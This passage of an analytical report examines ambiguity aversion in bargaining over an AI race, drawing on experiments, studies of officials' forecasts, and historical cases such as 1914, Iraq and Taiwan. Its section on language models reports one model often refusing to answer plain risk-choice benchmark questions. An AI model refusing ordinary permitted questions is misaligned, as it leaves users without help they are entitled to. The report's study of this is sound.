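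In quite a few sessions, the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from completing its most advanced AI. Only a few sessions produced an agreement to slow down or to develop such a system jointly. The facilitator then secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one chose to cheat. No team delayed deploying its most advanced system because of safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every session. Some players paused development earlier, and those games often ended better.

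The facilitators came to believe that a good outcome often requires a prior agreement to protect each state's autonomy, whoever wins. In the running example, such an agreement would raise the value of losing above 0. But they struggled to see what would stop a winner from breaking it.

These sessions are useful for discovering moves that a simple model leaves out, such as stealing a rival's AI model just before the end. They are much weaker evidence of how often anything would happen. The facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' actions and co-wrote the paper, and they filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions. A session also ends soon after the final turn, so a team that cheats late has little retaliation to fear. Players were uncertain about almost everything, but there were no matching sessions with known odds to compare them with.

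### A treatment that would isolate ambiguity aversion

The war, race and role-playing games never compared known odds with unknown ones. The two public-good experiments did, but their players had no rival to defeat. None of these studies shows whether ambiguity aversion makes people more willing to settle instead of fighting or racing.

A small change to Abbink and colleagues' game could test this. Suppose the rising power hands over 8 tokens in the first stage and promises a further payment in the second. Some declining powers learn that their chance of winning an early war is 80%, and others learn only that it is between 70% and 90%. Some learn that the promise has a 75% chance of being kept, and others learn only that the chance is between 50% and 100%. If the promise is broken, the declining power receives nothing more. Before seeing the promised amount, each declining power states the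 smallest second payment it would accept.

| Chance of winning | Chance the promise is kept | Expected utility at the midpoints accepts | Maxmin accepts |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Known | Known | 4 | 4 |
| Range | Known | 4 | 1.3 |
| Known | Range | 4 | 6 |
| Range | Range | 4 | 2 |

These figures assume that players value tokens in proportion to their number. Risk aversion or a preference for fairness could change the figures, but for a player who uses the midpoints, the change should be the same in all four treatments. Any differences between treatments would therefore reflect the effect of ambiguity. The instructions should state explicitly that the exact odds are unknown, and an urn filled in advance could determine them, so that nobody suspects the other player of rigging the game.

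An urn can't represent doubt about a person, so another version of the experiment could use promises made by earlier players. If 75% of them had kept their word, the experimenter could truthfully tell some players that figure and tell others only that it was between 50% and 100%. If the range affects players more when it describes people than when it describes an urn, better information about a rival's past conduct might help a settlement more than equally precise information about the technology.

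## Measured ambiguity attitudes of officials and experts

Most of the games tested students or members of the public, who may treat unknown odds differently from a minister or a chief executive. Researchers have also tested some officials directly, mostly with bets on urns like Ellsberg's. In these tests, attitudes to ambiguity depend on how likely people think they are to win and on whether they stand to gain or lose, so the results don't show that people dislike ambiguity in general.

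### Likely gains and long shots

Suppose an urn holds balls of ten colours in unknown proportions. If nine of the colours win, people tend to prefer a known 90% chance to a bet on the urn. If only one colour wins, many prefer the urn to a known 10% chance. One explanation is that people who don't know the odds shift their estimates towards 50%, so they underestimate likely wins and overestimate unlikely ones.

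*Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses* (Baillon and Bleichrodt, 2015) reports two experiments in which outcomes depended on stock indices instead of urns. Participants showed a fourfold pattern of ambiguity attitudes.

| | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | Averse to ambiguity | Seeks ambiguity |
| Loss | Seeks ambiguity | Averse to ambiguity |

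The leader in an AI race sees winning as a likely gain, so its aversion to ambiguity favours a settlement. An actor that is far behind could see the race as an unlikely gain or a likely loss, and in both cases unknown odds make racing, or a desperate attack on the leader's project, more attractive. A small chance of losing control of AI is an unlikely loss, which people tend to dislike more when they don't know the odds.

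This weakens one of the bargaining results, in which the trailing country's caution contributed most to making a settlement possible. In that example, the trailing side's chance of winning was between 0.1 and 0.6, racing reduced each side's payoff by 0.05, and a leader maximizing expected utility demanded at least 0.60 of the prize. If the trailing side puts a weight of *w* on its best case and the rest on its worst, it will concede at most 0.95 − 0.5*w* to the leader, so no deal is possible when *w* is above 0.7. However, a country with a chance of up to 0.6 may not think it is unlikely to win. The pattern better fits a third country with a chance between 0 and 0.2, which also has less power to disrupt a settlement.

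Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann point out that hundreds of experiments have used Ellsberg's basic bet, which offers a gain at roughly even odds, while many applications of the theory concern losses and rare events. Even for moderate gains, some experiments find little ambiguity aversion. In *Ambiguity attitudes and social interactions*, Charness, Karni and Levin (2013) found that a large majority of their participants were neutral toward ambiguity and that few were consistently averse to it.

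### Policymakers at the Paris climate conference

For *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, the economists Berger and Bosetti interviewed 80 people from 49 countries at the UN climate conference in Paris in December 2015 and presented them with Ellsberg's bet. Forty-three were negotiators, including three heads of delegation. The others included 19 representatives of non-governmental organisations and 10 researchers.

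Participants could win €50 by guessing the colour of a ball. They chose between a known urn, with 50 red and 50 black balls, and each of three alternatives, or said that they were indifferent:

- **Compound risk:** a coin toss decides whether the urn holds only red balls or only black ones.
- **Disagreeing experts:** one expert says that all the balls are red, and another, with an equally good record, says that they are all black.
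- **Ambiguity:** the urn holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion.

Someone who maximizes expected utility and has no reason to favour either colour is indifferent between all four urns. Berger and Bosetti later gave the same choices to 189 university students, with a smaller prize.

| Alternative to the known urn | Policymakers preferring the known urn | Policymakers indifferent | Students preferring the known urn | Students indifferent |
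|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Compound risk | 30% | 51% | 17% | 71% |
| Disagreeing experts | 51% | 29% | 62% | 31% |
| Ambiguity | 57.5% | 27.5% | 70% | 21% |

Most policymakers were therefore averse to ambiguity, though a smaller share of them than of the students. About half also avoided the urn on which the experts disagreed. Of the three urns, that one is closest to the situation of a government whose intelligence agencies give it different odds of winning.

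The coin-toss urn tests whether people avoid ambiguity because they get the arithmetic wrong. It gives the same even chance of winning as the known urn, so anyone who avoids it either hasn't combined the two steps correctly or dislikes odds that come in stages. Of those who were averse to ambiguity, 22 of 46 policymakers and 93 of 133 students were indifferent between the coin-toss urn and the known one. Many people who do the arithmetic correctly therefore still avoid unknown odds. *Words or Numbers?* (2025) cites further support from a later experiment, in which an intervention designed to reduce aversion to compound risk had no effect on ambiguity aversion.

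The result is weaker for the negotiators. Only 15 of the 43 negotiators were indifferent between the coin-toss urn and the known one, compared with 26 of the 37 other participants. Of the 30 negotiators who disliked or sought ambiguity, 23 were also not indifferent on the coin toss. Confusion about probability may therefore explain more of the negotiators' behaviour than one would infer from the overall figures.

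Berger and Bosetti attribute the difference partly to numerical skill and country of origin. About 74% of policymakers from OECD countries, which are mostly rich, were indifferent to the coin toss, compared with 28% of those from other countries. Neither skill nor origin had a significant effect on whether people were neutral towards ambiguity, so training officials in statistics might improve their calculations without changing their attitudes to unknown odds.

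The strength of the policymakers' aversion is harder to judge. Both urns in each pair paid the same prize, so the choices don't distinguish someone who would have switched for one extra euro from someone who would have demanded another fifty. A policymaker who follows the smooth ambiguity model with a relative aversion of only 0.1, trusts both experts equally and is neutral towards ordinary risk would value the disagreeing-experts urn at about €23 and the known urn at €25, and so would choose the known urn. But in the running example, with equal weight on a 0.4 and a 0.9 chance of winning, the same policymaker would value the race at 64.5 and turn down a settlement share worth 60. Asking officials how much more the unknown urn would have to pay before they chose it would give much better evidence of whether they would settle.

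The stakes were also low, since each participant had only a one-in-fifty chance of playing for real money. Berger and Bosetti acknowledge that evidence linking such bets to behaviour outside the laboratory is fairly scarce, though some studies find a link. They also list earlier experiments that found ambiguity aversion among managers, actuaries, business owners, trade union leaders and farmers, so the aversion isn't limited to students or diplomats.

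### Officials who trust their own estimates

Ambiguity can affect a decision only if the decision maker notices it, and a leader who is sure of a single estimate sees none.

A companion study at the Paris conference suggests that officials can be slow to give up an estimate. In *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues asked 217 attendees, more than half of them negotiators, to assign probabilities to four ranges of warming by 2100. They then showed the attendees climate models' forecasts for a particular emissions path and asked for the probabilities on that path.

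About 19% of the attendees adopted the forecasts almost exactly and 61% moved towards them. On average, though, the attendees gave the forecasts less weight than their own earlier beliefs. A comparison group of 140 business students started from similar beliefs and moved closer to the forecasts.

Bosetti and colleagues offer several explanations. The policymakers were more confident in their first answers than the students were. Negotiators may have been reluctant to depart from their country's official position. Some participants may have answered an easier question, about how much warming they expected overall, without taking the path of emissions as given. Only 18% of the policymakers initially gave probabilities that added up to 100%, so the researchers had to rescale most of the answers.

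Suppose an official believes that their country has a 0.75 chance of winning an AI race and then sees good evidence for 0.5. If the official gives the evidence a weight of one third, the new estimate is 0.67. Under expected utility, the official still prefers the race to a share worth 60, although the evidence alone would favour settling. For this reason, two governments that received the same joint assessment could still have very different estimates. Officials can more easily defend keeping their own view on AI than on climate, because no set of tested models forecasts who will win the race.

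Policymakers moved closer to the scientific forecasts when the chart showed every model's estimate as well as the overall range, while the students responded about equally to each format. An assessment of an AI race could also show each forecaster's estimate, but an official using maxmin might consider only the most pessimistic one.

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025) provides much more evidence of overconfidence. Between 2015 and 2023, 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners made 63,130 judgments in surveys at four defence colleges. When they said a statement had a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 58% of the time. About 96% of them would have scored better if they had made every judgment with less certainty.

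In the running example, an official who puts the chance of winning at 0.9 rejects any share worth less than 90. If the true chance in such cases were 0.58, the race would be worth 58, and an official who knew this and maximised expected utility would accept the share worth 60. The survey average may not apply to forecasts about AI, but it shows how overconfidence could prevent a settlement that officials with accurate estimates would accept without any ambiguity aversion.

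Friedman also found that officials were especially prone to false positives, giving too high a probability to statements that turned out to be untrue. This could favour racing, since an official may be too ready to believe both "we will win" and "they will cheat". Friedman recommends that intelligence agencies always consider several hypotheses. For a settlement, analysts could assess "they will comply" separately from "they will cheat" and check whether the two probabilities add up to one.

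Two minutes of training significantly reduced the officials' overconfidence. In an AI race, similar training might lead an official to replace a confident estimate of 0.9 with a range, which would lower the value of racing under maxmin. It might also make the official less sure of the other side's promise, so the training wouldn't necessarily favour a settlement.

### Probabilities in words and numbers

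Officials often receive probabilities in words that hide how uncertain an estimate is. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal recommended sending 40,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan because this offered "the best prospect for success", without saying how good that prospect was. In 2015 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts not to use percentages to express likelihood.

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser 2017) used survey experiments with 407 national security professionals and 3,017 members of the public to test whether numbers change decisions. People who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information. The common worry that precise numbers make a guess look scientific would suggest the opposite. So would ambiguity aversion, since people who dislike vague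 odds should be more willing to act once they see exact ones.

This doesn't show that officials like ambiguity, because a phrase such as "good chance" differs from a range of probabilities. A listener may hear it as 80% and feel no doubt. If so, vague language hides ambiguity, while hearing a number such as 65% reminds the listener how much could go wrong. *Words or Numbers?* instead treats verbal probabilities as ambiguous and uses ambiguity aversion to explain how people respond to them.

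For AI, the effect of giving officials numerical odds may depend on which option they regard as risky. A preventive attack is the clearest example of a risky option, and putting a number on its chance of success might reduce support for it. But if officials see racing as normal and a settlement as risky, exact odds that the other side will comply could make them less willing to settle.

Friedman and colleagues found that when people produced their own estimates, giving numbers instead of words magnified their overconfidence, especially among the least accurate participants. An official may therefore decide more carefully with numbers from a well-calibrated analyst than with their own.

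A single probability still doesn't show how much the analysts know. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) distinguishes the probability that a judgment is true from the analysts' confidence in their assessment. "A 65% chance, with low confidence" might describe the running example's range of 0.4 to 0.9, while the same estimate with high confidence might mean 0.6 to 0.7. An official maximizing expected utility at the midpoint can ignore the difference, but one using maxmin needs to know the range.

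### Trusting people and trusting chance

Doubt about a settlement is mostly doubt about what other people will do. In 2004 the economists Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser described betrayal aversion, a reluctance to take a risk that depends on another person when the same risk would be acceptable in a lottery. Participants in their study stated the lowest probability of a good result at which they would give up a sure payment. They required a higher probability when a stranger's choice decided the result than when a random draw did.

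Betrayal aversion differs from ambiguity aversion because it can arise even when people know the odds. Betrayal-averse people mind being cheated more than losing the same amount by bad luck. Suppose being cheated lowers the utility of the maxmin actor in the running example by another 15 units, so that a broken promise is worth −15 instead of 0. The lowest chance of compliance at which the actor accepts the doubtful share then rises from two thirds to about 73%.

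Better statistics about past compliance would reduce ambiguity but not the aversion to being betrayed. Terms that rely less on the other side's goodwill, such as chips deposited in a third country, could reduce both. It is uncertain how far the laboratory result applies to governments. A diplomat who expects other states to pursue their own interests may not feel betrayed when one does, although voters might.

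### Cabinets, boards and their advisers

None of these studies tested people who run AI companies or set AI policy, and there is reason to think the two groups would differ. Berger and Bosetti mention Chip Heath and Amos Tversky's competence hypothesis, which holds that people are more willing to bet on uncertain events in fields where they feel knowledgeable. A laboratory's chief scientist might therefore be happy to bet on their own forecast of the race, while a minister who has to rely on that scientist could find the same bet uncomfortably ambiguous.

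Cabinets and boards also decide as groups, and voting can magnify a common attitude. A committee of fifteen chosen at random would have an ambiguity-averse majority about 72% of the time if 57.5% of potential members were averse, as at the Paris conference, but less than 1% of the time if 22% were, as in Ivanov's games. Real committees aren't random samples, and one forceful leader may decide for everyone. Still, the calculation shows why disagreement about how common ambiguity aversion is among individuals makes it so hard to predict what a cabinet would do.

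Having to answer for a decision seems to make people more averse to ambiguity, at least in urn experiments. In 1986 the psychologist Shawn Curley and colleagues found that people avoided the ambiguous option more often when others would see how their choice turned out. A bad result may look more like poor judgment than bad luck when the odds were unknown.

It is unclear whether leaders would find an AI race or a settlement harder to defend. A leader who raced and lost control of the technology would face severe criticism, but so would one who trusted a rival and was cheated. If colleagues and voters already expect a race, accountability may make leaders fear a broken settlement more than a lost race.

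Formal analysis might change the attitude more than discussion does. Friedman's participants answered surveys from intuition, and other researchers have found different results in judgments that analysts made as part of their work. David Mandel and Alan Barnes studied 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit and found them underconfident. Nicholas Miller studied 199 American intelligence judgments about the spread of nuclear weapons, which were very overconfident at first but improved over time. The studies differ too much in subject and method to attribute the different results to the review process alone, but a cabinet that relies on written assessments may recognize more of the ambiguity than one that relies on its members' instincts.

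### Advice from language models

Officials may also consult language models, whose advice could reflect the models' own attitudes to unknown odds. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered several small open-weight models a choice between an urn with equal numbers of red and blue balls and an urn with an unknown mix. Most models chose the known urn almost every time, much more often than people typically do. One model seemed neutral, but its choices depended largely on the order in which the options appeared.

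This is weaker evidence of ambiguity aversion than it looks. The bet paid only on red, whereas Ellsberg's bettors could choose their colour, so an estimate that the unknown urn held fewer red balls would have led to the same choice. The sample prompt also required a choice between the urns, and the researchers turned off random sampling, so a model with no preference could have picked the same urn every time.

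In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested twelve older models on classic experiments about preferences and beliefs. On questions about preferences, larger and more advanced models gave answers that were more like people's and further from expected utility. Telling a model to think like a rational investor who uses expected utility reduced these departures only modestly.

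*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the latest models came close to maximizing expected value when choosing between a sure payment and a gamble with known, even odds. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and Opus 5.5 often refused to answer. The benchmark included no unknown odds, so it doesn't show how these models would choose if the probability were given only as a range, such as 0.4 to 0.9.

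A model's advice on whether to race or settle could depend on how it handles such a range, so an official who followed the advice would adopt a decision rule without choosing it. Asking the model for the smallest acceptable share under several rules would make the choice of rule explicit.

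## Historical cases of deliberate ambiguity

In international politics, rivals often hide the odds from each other, as a researcher hides them from the players in an experiment. Governments have kept others uncertain about which weapons they own, which allies they would fight for and how they would respond to an attack, usually hoping that the others would fear the worst and hold back.

### A threat that doesn't name its target

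In 2000 the economist Joseph Greenberg described peace talks in which this works. Two small countries negotiate while a great power mediates. Country A chooses peace or war first, and country B chooses only if A has chosen peace. If war breaks out, the great power punishes one country and supports the other, but it can't tell which of them started the war. Sass (2013), in *Ellsberg Games and the Strategic Use of Ambiguity*, uses these payoffs:

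| Choice | Great power's response | Country A | Country B | Great power |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both choose peace | None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A chooses war | Punishes A | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| A chooses war | Punishes B | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| B alone chooses war | Punishes A | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| B alone chooses war | Punishes B | 6 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose both countries know that the great power would punish A with probability *P*. Starting a war is worth 9(1 − *P*) to A and 9*P* to B. Peace is worth 4 to each, so A keeps the peace only if *P* is at least 5/9, and B only if *P* is at most 4/9. No value of *P* meets both conditions. If the great power chose whom to punish by tossing a fair coin, each country would expect 4.5 from starting a war. War is certain in the game's only Nash equilibrium.

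If *P* could instead be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, two countries that use maxmin both choose peace. A assumes 0.6 and B assumes 0.4, so each values starting a war at 3.6. The great power also gains, because it gets 4 from peace and only 0.5 on average from the war.

In this theory, parts of which Sass published with Frank Riedel, the great power must not know what it would do. It acts as though it will decide by drawing from an urn whose contents it hasn't seen. A government could come close to this by leaving the decision to circumstances that nobody can foresee.

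The threat also depends on peace being safe. In Greenberg's game, only the value of war is uncertain. If peace might collapse and leave a country with nothing, both countries would prefer war once the lowest probability they considered possible for peace holding fell below 90%. At 90%, peace with a payoff of 4 is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, the same value each country assigns to war.

The two countries could also defeat the threat by insuring each other. When A starts a war, the two get 9 between them, compared with 8 from peace. If the favoured country promised to split its gains, each would have 4.5 for certain. Enemies are unlikely to arrange this, but hedging can also defeat ambiguity in other settings. *Ambiguous Contracts* (2023) considers someone who hires an agent and gains by leaving the agent unsure which payment rule applies. This advantage disappears if the agent can hedge by choosing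 actions at random.

Greenberg had in mind the American mediation between Israel and Egypt after their 1973 war. According to Sass, Henry Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that both countries feared punishment if the talks broke down, and that this fear helped the talks succeed. Either ambiguity aversion or simple pessimism would explain that fear. If each country thought it had a 60% chance of being the one punished, both would keep the peace even if they were maximizing expected utility. Sass acknowledges that several theories without ambiguity aversion also allow the peaceful outcome.

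### When doubt about weapons deters

*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a great power facing a small country that might secretly acquire advanced weapons. The great power's leader may be a dove who doesn't want to attack, a hawk who attacks in any case, or an opportunist who attacks only if the small country seems likely to be unarmed. Inspections cost little and are always accurate, but the small country can refuse them.

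In the cases Baliga and Sjöström focus on, the small country tries to arm under full openness because opportunists would attack if they saw that it had no weapons. If it can refuse inspections, doubt about whether it is armed gives it some of the protection that weapons would, so it may try to arm less often. The benefit to the great power depends on what the weapons cost. If they are very expensive, the small country stays unarmed even under inspection, so ambiguity does not help the great power. If they are cheap, the small country will probably try to get them anyway, and opportunists would rather know whether it succeeded. At intermediate costs, even opportunists are better off not knowing whether it is armed.

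In the model, a country that has the weapons keeps quiet about them because there is a small chance that its leader would share them with terrorists, and the great power might take disclosure as a sign of such a leader. The drawback of silence is that some opportunists then attack a country that turns out to be armed.

Baliga and Sjöström's players know the relevant probabilities, so they face risk. Suppose instead that a great power knows only that the chance another country is armed is between 0 and 40%. An opportunistic power gains 10 by attacking an unarmed country and loses 30 by attacking an armed one. A fearful power gains nothing from conquest, and it loses 10 by attacking an unarmed country, 30 by attacking an armed one, and 60 by leaving an armed one alone.

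| Great power | Chance of weapons it uses | Attack | Wait | Choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Opportunist, midpoint | 20% | 2 | 0 | Attack |
| Opportunist, maxmin | 40% | −6 | 0 | Wait |
| Fearful, midpoint | 20% | −14 | −12 | Wait |
| Fearful, maxmin | 40% | −18 | −24 | Attack |

Vagueness restrains an enemy that assumes the worst if that enemy wants an easy victory, but provokes it if it wants to remove a danger. A small country with one enemy of each kind can't reassure the one that fears it without encouraging the one that wants an easy victory.

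*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) examines ambiguity that makes rivals fearful. It argues that most large, rapid shifts in power result from military investment. If rivals can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace prevails. If a state can hide its investment, it may be tempted to present its new strength as a fait accompli. A rival that knows this may attack without conclusive evidence that a military programme exists.

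So openness brings peace in Debs and Monteiro's theory but an arms programme in Baliga and Sjöström's, partly because the stronger side sees different things. Debs and Monteiro assume that openness exposes the investment itself, while Baliga and Sjöström's inspectors find only finished weapons and can't tell whether a country without any has tried to build them. Inspections that catch an attempt early should therefore do more for peace than inspections that only count finished weapons.

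### Israel's nuclear opacity

Israel has never officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. According to a press account that Baliga and Sjöström quote, this is a way to have a deterrent without the sanctions or regional arms race that an open declaration might bring.

At least one of Israel's adversaries, Saddam Hussein, treated its arsenal as a fact and wanted to balance it, according to *Regime Strategic Intent*. This document is part of the 2004 report of the Iraq Survey Group, which searched for Iraq's weapons after the American-led invasion. Someone who is sure that a rival is armed isn't responding to ambiguity, so Israel's silence probably did more to limit diplomatic damage than to frighten Iraq.

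The record of deterrence is mixed. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, although they were trying to recover territory rather than destroy the country. The Iraq Survey Group recovered a tape of a January 1991 conversation in which Saddam told his commanders to prepare chemical and biological weapons for use against Israeli cities. Iraq then fired only conventional missiles at Israel. Fear of nuclear retaliation would explain this restraint, but so would American warnings or doubts about whether the warheads would work.

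### Iraq's missing weapons

Iraq lost nearly all of its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons capability in 1991. Saddam wanted to end the United Nations' sanctions while keeping the expertise to rebuild it. When he told his inner circle that the weapons were gone, he rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt, because he thought certainty would encourage his enemies to attack. According to the Acronym Institute, Charles Duelfer, who led the Iraq Survey Group, said that Saddam had admitted being deliberately ambiguous to deter Iran. RFE/RL reported that many senior Iraqi officers were themselves unsure until late 2002 whether the weapons were gone.

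Iran didn't invade Iraq, though in April 2001 it fired more than 60 missiles at an Iranian opposition group's base there. Fear of chemical weapons may have held it back, but Iraqi leaders also thought that Iran's forces were unready and had poor morale, and some expected other countries to stop an invasion. We can't tell from the Iraqi leaders' testimony what leaders in Tehran feared.

The United States responded more like the fearful power in the table. Middle East Forum's *About Those Iraqi WMD* describes how Saddam wanted the world to believe he had weapons of mass destruction and realised only later that he needed to persuade Western governments they were gone. By then, years of concealment had made a denial hard to believe.

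Worst-case reasoning is only one explanation for the invasion. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. A president who accepted that estimate would have perceived little ambiguity, and overconfidence could explain the decision just as well. Some officials also wanted to remove Saddam for other reasons. According to the Arms Control Association, President Bush argued after Duelfer's findings came out that Iraq had kept the knowledge, means and intent to produce weapons. If that was reason enough for war, even proof that the stockpile was gone might not have prevented it, because inspectors can't verify what a leader intends to do later.

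Saddam prepared for the worst from Iran but counted on the United States not to invade. His intelligence service had not contradicted Iran's claim that its reactors were peaceful, yet Iraq assumed that Iran was trying to build nuclear weapons. Throughout the 1990s, he regarded an American invasion as the most dangerous threat to his rule but thought it very unlikely.

This evidence is unusually rich but has weaknesses. Many of the detained officials feared prosecution, and some blamed people who had died or fled. Analysts checked the officials' statements against captured documents, but they could talk to only a few senior people about some of the events.

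### Britain's unclear commitment in 1914

In 1914 Germany gambled that Britain would stay out of the war. According to *Ambiguity causes conflict*, the British and French armed forces had been holding talks for years and had secretly planned to send a British force to France. British leaders still avoided explicitly promising to fight, and German leaders invaded Belgium although they knew this might bring Britain in.

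Maxmin would have required German leaders to plan for British intervention, but they might have attacked even if they had been certain of it, because they also feared that Russia was growing stronger, and their plan depended on defeating France quickly by way of Belgium. Britain's vagueness was also not entirely strategic. The cabinet was divided until the last days of the crisis, so ministers could hardly have told Germany what they would do.

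Events in 1939 suggest that a public promise would not necessarily have solved the problem, because even a clear commitment can leave both sides unsure whether it will be honoured. Britain and France formally guaranteed Poland's independence, but Hitler doubted that they would keep their word after their conduct over Czechoslovakia the year before. Poland assumed the best of its allies and stationed many of its troops near the German border, counting on a large French offensive that never came.

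### American policy on Taiwan

American policy on Taiwan resembles Greenberg's peace talks, and it is about as close as a real government comes to Sass's urn with unseen contents. A 1979 law provides for arms sales to Taiwan but doesn't commit the United States to fight for it. China has to consider that the United States might intervene against an invasion, while Taiwan has to consider that it might not, especially if a formal declaration of independence had provoked the war. In 1995 Joseph Nye, then a senior Pentagon official, told Chinese officials that neither they nor the Americans knew what the United States would do, because it would depend on the circumstances.

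China has not invaded, and Taiwan has not formally declared independence. But China may have held back because crossing the strait is difficult, because a war would ruin its trade, or because its leaders hope to gain control of Taiwan without one. China has built missiles and warships that could keep American forces at a distance, as a government would if it planned for the worst case or simply thought intervention likely. These preparations also show a drawback of vagueness, since a rival that plans for intervention can make it harder.

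Deliberate ambiguity sometimes suits both sides. In 1972 the United States acknowledged the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China without saying that it agreed, and both governments understood what the wording left open. YaleGlobal's *Leveraging Ambiguity in Foreign Relations* argues that ambiguity adds to global risk but can help when the parties consent to it. That consent is missing when a state makes its rival guess whether an attack is coming.

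### How much four famous cases can establish

The cases are good evidence that leaders sometimes create doubt on purpose and that others can read the same doubt in opposite ways. We can't learn much from them about how often the tactic works, because historians study 1914 and Iraq for their disastrous outcomes, and Israel and Taiwan are famous partly because their policies have lasted so long. Nobody has a list of the occasions when a vague threat quietly prevented a war or had no effect.

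Even a random sample of four cases would reveal very little. If Israel and Taiwan count as successes and the other two as failures, a standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 93%. The cases are also hard to classify. Iraq's vagueness may have succeeded against Iran and failed against the United States, and an invasion would turn Taiwan from a success into a failure.

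The cases also do not establish that any government used maxmin. Evidence that leaders considered a range of probabilities and acted on the worst of them is rare, because officials seldom record their reasoning in those terms and often have reason to disguise it. Bas and Schub found that wars were less common when their outcomes were harder to predict. Their study covers many more cases, but it concerns uncertainty in general rather than doubt that someone created deliberately.

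The cases are most useful as a source of questions to ask about a new one. Does the doubt concern the danger of attacking or the danger of waiting? Would compliance be safe? Does the rival have several audiences to satisfy?

### Keeping an AI rival guessing

Governments and companies can be deliberately vague about many aspects of AI. Outsiders can test a model that a company has released, but they can only guess at the abilities of one it uses internally. A government can refuse to say how far a rival's AI project could go before it would sabotage the project, as deterrence through mutual assured AI malfunction may require. It can also leave open what it would do with a decisive lead.

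Suppose one side, the leader, tries to deter its rival in these ways, and the rival uses maxmin with the payoffs of the running example. When the leader is fairly open, the rival sees at least a 0.7 chance that the leader will keep its promise, so settling is worth at least 0.7 × 60 = 42. The rival also sees at least a 0.4 chance of winning a race and at least a 0.6 chance of succeeding in an attack, which is worth 45 if it succeeds. The table shows how different kinds of vagueness change the worst expected utility of each option.

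| What the leader leaves vague | Settle | Race | Attack | Rival's choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Nothing more than it must | 42 | 40 | 27 | Settle |
| How capable its unreleased models are | 24 | 30 | 27 | Race |
| When it would sabotage a racing project | 42 | 28 | 27 | Settle |
| Whether it would sabotage permitted projects too | 29 | 28 | 27 | Settle, barely |
| How it would treat a defeated rival | 27 | 10 | 7 | Settle |

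The second row shows the dangerous case, in which the leader hides its best models to make the rival despair of winning. This lowers the rival's worst-case estimate of its chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.3. But a leader with a powerful secret model might also be able to break the agreement safely, so the rival's worst-case estimate of the chance that the leader keeps its promise falls from 0.7 to 0.4. The rival races because it has lost more confidence in the settlement than in the race.

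The threat of sabotage works better because its vagueness mainly affects racing. The chance that the leader would sabotage a racing project could be anything up to 0.3. A rival that assumes the worst therefore values racing at 28 instead of 40, while the value of the settlement doesn't change. Most of this benefit disappears if the rival fears that the leader might also sabotage research that the agreement allows. As in Greenberg's game, a vague threat of punishment has to come with a clear promise that those who comply are safe.

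In the last row, defeat could be worth as little as −50 because the leader might exploit its dominance. This lowers the value of racing most, because in the worst case racing is the most likely of the three options to end in defeat. But the leader's silence about its intentions probably also makes its promise less believable. If the lowest chance of compliance fell to 0.5, settling would be worth only 5, and the rival would race.

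None of this deters a rival that uses the midpoint of each range, because such a rival races in every row of the table. The leader would therefore be relying on the rival to assume the worst case, as Britain might have hoped Germany would in 1914.

Vague thresholds can also fail by accident. The steps towards superintelligence are likely to be small and uneven, according to *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, so the two sides might disagree about whether anyone had crossed a threshold. Each would watch the other with near-paranoia, which would make misperception more likely.

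### Partial transparency and its costs

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would make its policy public, work with China on dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and avoid using new AI capabilities to subjugate other countries. It would also invest in better intelligence about foreign AI programmes. The essay grants that promises alone would not be enough, because the two governments trust each other too little, but presents the promises as a basis for further steps.

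The same strategy includes hiding and dispersing parts of the AI infrastructure so that an enemy can't destroy it, but a rival could mistake the hidden sites for a secret project. Nuclear powers have managed a similar problem by declaring how many missile submarines they have while keeping the submarines' positions secret. An AI agreement might likewise require governments to declare their total computing power and its purpose to inspectors without publishing every location. The comparison is imperfect, because the number of submarines is a good guide to a country's nuclear forces, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a military one.

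A leader that wants a settlement should give priority to proving that it is keeping the agreement. In the second row of the table, evidence that raised the lowest chance of compliance from 0.4 to 0.5 would make the settlement worth 30, the same as the race. If the leader also revealed that its models were weaker than the rival had feared, and the rival's lowest chance of winning rose back to 0.4, the lowest chance of compliance would have to reach two thirds for the settlement to match the race. Publishing detailed comparisons of capability could therefore make the race look more winnable. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that rivals who learn they are nearly level may cut safety to get ahead.

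Demanding openness can also backfire. In one version of Baliga and Sjöström's model, the great power can first send either a conciliatory message or a tough one, which amounts to asking for inspections. The tough message makes the small country more likely to arm, because it expects its weakness to become visible. Likewise, a country that expected inspectors to expose how far behind it was in AI might speed up its programme before they arrived.

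The conciliatory message has a different weakness, because hawks also send it to keep the small country unarmed until they attack. It reassures the small country only if the fraction of hawks among all hawks and doves is below the cost of the weapons programme divided by the expected value of the weapons to the small country if it is attacked. If this ratio is 0.3, the message can work when a quarter of hawks and doves are hawks, but not when a third are. The more valuable a country thinks advanced AI would be for its defence, the lower the ratio, and the harder it is for a conciliatory message to persuade that country to hold back.
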